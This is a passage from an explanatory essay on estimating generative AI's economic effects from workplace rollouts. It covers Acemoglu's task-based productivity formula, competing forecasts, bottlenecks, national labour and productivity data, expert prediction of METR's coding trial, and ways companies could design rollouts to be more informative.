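- Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, estimate an average gain of 17% across many tasks and methods. Experiments tended to show larger gains than quasi-experiments, as natural experiments and similar designs are often called.
- *AI and jobs* (2025), a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and Merola, reports gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments.
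- *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers programming and measures effects in standard deviations. It finds 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two are not significantly different from zero.

All three suggest that laboratory results overstate what happens at work. Fruits and Stout's review gives the example of Copilot, whose users finished a task 55.8% faster in a controlled test, roughly double the gain in pull requests at the three companies. The comparison is loose because the two figures measure different things. The programming review also can't show that AI has no effect in companies, because a non-significant estimate may result from too few studies.

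Pooling studies reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. The letters worked in all of Opower's first ten trials, but their average effect was still a third too high for the sites that followed. Surveys of ordinary workers are one check on this bias, since they don't depend on which firms agree to take part. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026) draws on representative surveys in seven countries, in which workers report saving a few per cent of their working hours. That is far below 15 to 30%, but the surveys average over every task in a week, including those that AI doesn't affect, and people can misjudge their own savings, as METR's developers did.

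## Using rollout estimates to forecast AI's economic effects

Forecasting AI's effect on a whole economy from a 15% gain in one call centre requires assumptions about how much other work resembles the work there and how widely firms will use AI for it. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses four numbers to make this extrapolation, and estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The paper was published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, and many later forecasts use its method.

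### From one call centre to the whole economy

The method rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose customer support makes up 1% of GDP, and AI lets firms provide the same support at 10% lower cost. The saving frees resources worth 0.1% of GDP, which can produce something else, so total output rises by about 0.1%. For the whole economy we add up all the tasks:

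growth in TFP ≈ sum over tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the cost saving in that task)

Firms may also buy more support because it is cheaper, and some agents may move to other jobs. The theorem lets a forecaster ignore these shifts because, in a competitive economy, the last dollar spent on each task is worth the same, so moving a few dollars from one task to another hardly changes the total. This approximation works well for small changes but becomes less accurate as they grow.

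Acemoglu gives every affected task the same average saving, which leaves a simple product:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

- **20%** is the share of American work that AI could do or speed up. It comes from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate about 19,000 tasks. Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of it, and weighted occupations by their wages.
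- **23%** is the share of those tasks for which AI would pay for itself within ten years. Svanberg and colleagues estimated it for computer vision only, and Acemoglu applied it to all AI for want of a better figure.
- **27%** is the saving in labour costs. It is the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment with ChatGPT and the 14% in an early version of the call centre study.
- **53.5%** is labour's share of costs in the affected industries, because AI saves on wages and not on buildings or machines.

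The call-centre rollout supplies half of one of the four inputs to Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity by 0.66% over a decade. He thinks this figure is too high, because the experiments covered tasks with a clear measure of success. About a quarter of the affected tasks lack one. If he assumes a saving of 7% on those tasks, half the call centre's figure, the forecast falls to 0.53%. His forecast for GDP is somewhat larger, at 0.93 to 1.16% over the decade, because firms invest more when productivity rises.

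### The share of tasks matters most

Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the forecast, so each input's importance depends on how far it could plausibly move. The table varies the saving and the share of tasks while keeping labour's share at 53.5%. Aghion and Bunel, two economists with a larger forecast, use the 30% share of tasks and the 40% saving.

| | Share of tasks affected | Saving in labour costs | Rise in TFP over ten years |
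|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's main estimate | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Call centre result alone | 4.6% | 14% | 0.34% |
| With a fast coding experiment included | 4.6% | 36% | 0.89% |
| Higher saving | 4.6% | 40% | 0.98% |
| AI does the affected work for nothing | 4.6% | 100% | 2.5% |
| AI pays for itself in 30% of exposed tasks | 6.0% | 27% | 0.87% |
| Larger share of tasks | 30% | 27% | 4.3% |

Even if AI did the affected work at no cost, the gain would be smaller than from an ordinary saving on a larger share of tasks. The long debate over how to estimate the call centre's gain therefore matters little here. Estimates range from 10% to 29% depending on the method, and using 29% instead of 10% in place of the 14% raises the forecast only from 0.62% to 0.85%.

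The formula multiplies the share of tasks done with AI by the saving on those tasks, so forecasters need to enter an estimate of the effect of using AI, rather than of having access to it. If every firm gives its staff an assistant, staff use it for half of their tasks, and it saves 20% on each of those, the effect of access is 10%. A forecaster who enters 10% and multiplies it by the half of tasks done with AI gets 5%, because the calculation adjusts for the unused half twice. The call centre's figure is an effect of access, and agents there followed only 38% of the suggestions, so the formula may understate the gain a little. Site selection probably has the opposite effect.

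### Larger forecasts from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain ten times as large. They also made a second forecast, by analogy with earlier technological revolutions, of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The task-based side of the argument has a newer version from the research institute of Anthropic, which sells AI models. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set out three scenarios up to 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, shows the inputs side by side:

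| | Tasks AI could affect | Share of those done with AI | Cost saving | Labour's share | Rise in TFP | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years | 0.68 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in six years | 0.12 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in six years | 0.51 points |
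| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in six years | 2.10 points |

(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages. Their model works with the logarithms themselves, which are larger, so multiplying the percentages gives less than their results, for example 9.9% instead of 13.4% in the extreme scenario.)

The savings in the first four rows range from 26% to 40%. The shares of work done with AI range from 4% to 30% and account for most of the disagreement. Aghion and Bunel's saving is 1.5 times Acemoglu's, while their share of tasks is 6.5 times his.

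Forecasters can also interpret the same rollout differently. *What AI means for growth and jobs*, a later newspaper article by Aghion and Bunel, reports that the call centre's gain was almost 14% in the first month and about 25% from the third month on. Using 25% instead of 14% in Acemoglu's forecast would raise it to only 0.80%.

SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* forecasts that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, depending on how fast firms adopt it. According to Haskel and Corrado, published forecasts of this kind range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year.

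A different approach lets the saving grow as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extrapolates from experiments with models of different sizes to an average productivity boost of 175%, and estimates a 20% gain over ten years. With Acemoglu's other three inputs, 175% would give 4.3%, so most of the difference must come from higher values for those inputs. The 175% is also not a cost saving, which can never exceed 100%. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for the same output.

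Acemoglu's view has changed a little. In terms of the formula, he has become more optimistic about the saving but not much more about the share of tasks. According to MIT News, he told the Washington Post that he saw an acceleration at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, with agents much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. The current version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an October 2026 interview in which he said that agents had arrived faster than he expected but that adoption in production was still slow.

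### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only work that already exists. In a 2026 Fortune interview, Acemoglu said large gains would have to come from things workers could not do before, and gave the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. Rollout studies rarely measure such gains because they compare people doing the same job with and without the tool.

New activities can also raise GDP while making people worse off. Acemoglu cites an experiment in which students would have paid an average of about $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but also $19 a month to have everyone they knew, themselves included, stop. On those figures, each dollar of revenue comes with a loss of about 36 cents. If AI added 2% to GDP through such activities, people would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of GDP.

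A rollout gives the tool to some staff without changing the rest of the firm. That may be why Microsoft 365 Copilot cut the time people spent on email but not the time they spent in meetings. A firm that redesigned its work around AI might gain more, but redesign costs money and takes time. Acemoglu cites earlier research predicting that this slow phase would last at least 20 years for digital technology. A similar delay for AI would make the gains within his ten-year forecast smaller than the formula implies.

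Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm hands a task to a machine at about the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself brings almost no gain. The gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 5 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. If AI does a task today at exactly the cost of a worker, an estimate from a rollout this year would show no saving. If the AI's cost then falls by 5% a year relative to the worker's, the saving after ten years is about 40%.

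This is the strongest objection to using a single rollout in a ten-year forecast. It suggests that how fast the saving grows matters more than its size at the time of the study.

The formula counts a gain for one firm or worker as a gain for the economy. That is reasonable for a support agent who solves problems faster, but not for the increase in callbacks on Freelancer.com, because many of those callbacks may otherwise have gone to other applicants.

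**Bottlenecks.** If AI did a tenth of all work at no cost, and nothing could replace the other nine tenths, output could rise by only 11% (1 ÷ 0.9). It could rise by 23% with the degree of substitution that Acemoglu and Korinek et al. both assume elsewhere in their models. The simple product of the four inputs ignores substitution, so it becomes less accurate as the gains grow. If savings are measured in percentages, as in Acemoglu's paper, the product is 10% in this example, which is too low. If they are measured in logarithms, the product has no upper limit and overstates large gains. The overstatement is modest even in the extreme scenario, where the product is 14.4% and Korinek et al. publish 13.4%.

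Bottlenecks matter more over longer periods, and economists disagree about how much. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models in which hard-to-improve tasks hold back growth, and one in which growth can accelerate without limit if automation spreads fast enough.

**Faster research.** *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. The critic argues that even a modest shift towards computing in research could double productivity growth. Acemoglu left out science because he did not expect large advances to affect the economy within ten years. Korinek and colleagues include research and find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because new ideas take decades to accumulate. They call this a lower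 bound because their model omits some of the ways automation and research speed each other up.

### What national data can show

If AI were making workers much more productive, the gains might show up in pay, hours or national output. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly official records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives, workers reported benefits, and new AI-related tasks were widespread. Yet difference-in-differences estimates of the effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. The estimates reported in the abstract under the study's earlier title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rule out effects larger than 2% after two years, including among heavy users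 and early adopters.

However, earnings and hours do not directly measure output. If a chatbot makes a worker 3% more productive and the employer passes on a third of the gain, pay rises by 1%, which the Danish data cannot exclude. If the gain were 15%, the same share would raise pay by 5%, which the data do exclude. The study is therefore evidence against large gains that quickly raise pay, but firms could have kept the gains, lowered their prices or let staff work at an easier pace. The records also end before coding agents spread.

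In the United States, output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. It rose 2.2% over the year to the second quarter, according to the Bureau's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). Both figures are close to the 2.2% average for the current business cycle, so there is no visible surge.

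This is a before-and-after comparison of one country with no control group, so it cannot show how much output per hour would have risen without AI. A rise of 2.0% would be consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, and a rise of 1.4% with Aghion and Bunel's. The measure is also too noisy to settle the matter. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) revised its estimates of hours worked, which raised average growth for the cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. That revision is about three times the effect Acemoglu expects AI to have in a year.

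Korinek and colleagues see two explanations for the muted labour market data. AI's effects may stay small, or the economy may be at the very start of a large change. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the 2026 figures would look much the same either way.

### Can experts predict the result of a trial?

Forecasters fill gaps in the evidence with judgement, so the quality of that judgement matters. Before METR's coding trial reported its results, Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the outcome. The experts knew the trial's design, the projects and how many of the developers had used AI tools before, and they could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer.

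| | Predicted change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists | −39% |
| Machine learning experts | −38% |
| The developers themselves, beforehand | −24% |
| The developers themselves, afterwards | −20% |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** |

The experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', and both groups had the direction wrong. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they knew which tasks were long but misjudged how AI would change the time they took.

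Earlier experiments on set coding tasks had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, and the experts' forecasts fall almost exactly halfway between those figures. The experts may have applied these results to a different setting and underestimated how much the differences mattered, as macroeconomic forecasters do when they apply a call centre's saving to the rest of the economy.

One trial with 16 developers can't show that experts generally expect too much of AI. Forecasts made before staged rollouts also seem to be uncommon, so it is hard to assemble a track record. A much larger set of forecasts can be tested in 2030. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with good records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 1.7 to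 2.0% in standard forecasts. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. Better evidence from workplaces could narrow the disagreement about economic effects.

### How companies could make rollouts more useful

Companies already release AI features in stages, so many of the improvements would cost them little.

Firms could draw lots to decide the order in which people are trained, since a firm with training places for 50 people a week has to put somebody first anyway. Where people compete for the same customers or jobs, the firm should draw lots for the order of markets, not individuals.

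They could also register the schedule, main outcome and method before the first person gets access. The three Copilot trials were publicly registered after they ended, and Bloom and Moore registered theirs after the trial period. Early registration would also show how many trials companies start and never publish, which would help researchers assess site selection. Researchers could ask experts for predictions at the same time, as Becker and colleagues did.

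A small group could wait longer. Suppose a company has 10,000 support agents, whose output typically varies by 30% around the average, and gives the assistant to all but 500 chosen at random. The standard error of the comparison is

30 × √(1/500 + 1/9,500) ≈ 1.4 percentage points,

compared with 0.6 points if half the agents waited. That is precise enough to detect an effect of about 3% after a year or two, and the company gives up the benefit for only 5% of its staff. The difficulty is keeping the group intact. Microsoft's control group asked for Copilot until it got it, and many of METR's developers refused to work without AI, so a company may have to pay people to wait or start with tools they do not yet know.

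Repeating the estimate with each new model would measure how fast the saving grows, which is the number needed for Jones and Tonetti's argument. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* has begun this with experiments, and METR has tried to repeat its trial as tools improved. The MIT Stone Center built its calculator with inputs that the center can update, and it invites researchers to send new studies.

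Companies could also publish how many of the exposed tasks staff do with the tool, which their logs usually record. This would help forecasters estimate the share of tasks affected by AI, the input on which forecasts differ most. Uptake may be the most useful number for a forecaster in studies of individual tools, though these studies tend to treat it as something to correct for.

Finally, researchers could use rollouts to measure what customers pay for, since the gain in commits on GitHub had mostly disappeared by the time developers released software. Bloom and Moore's trial comes closest to doing this because its design lets them follow customers as well as staff.
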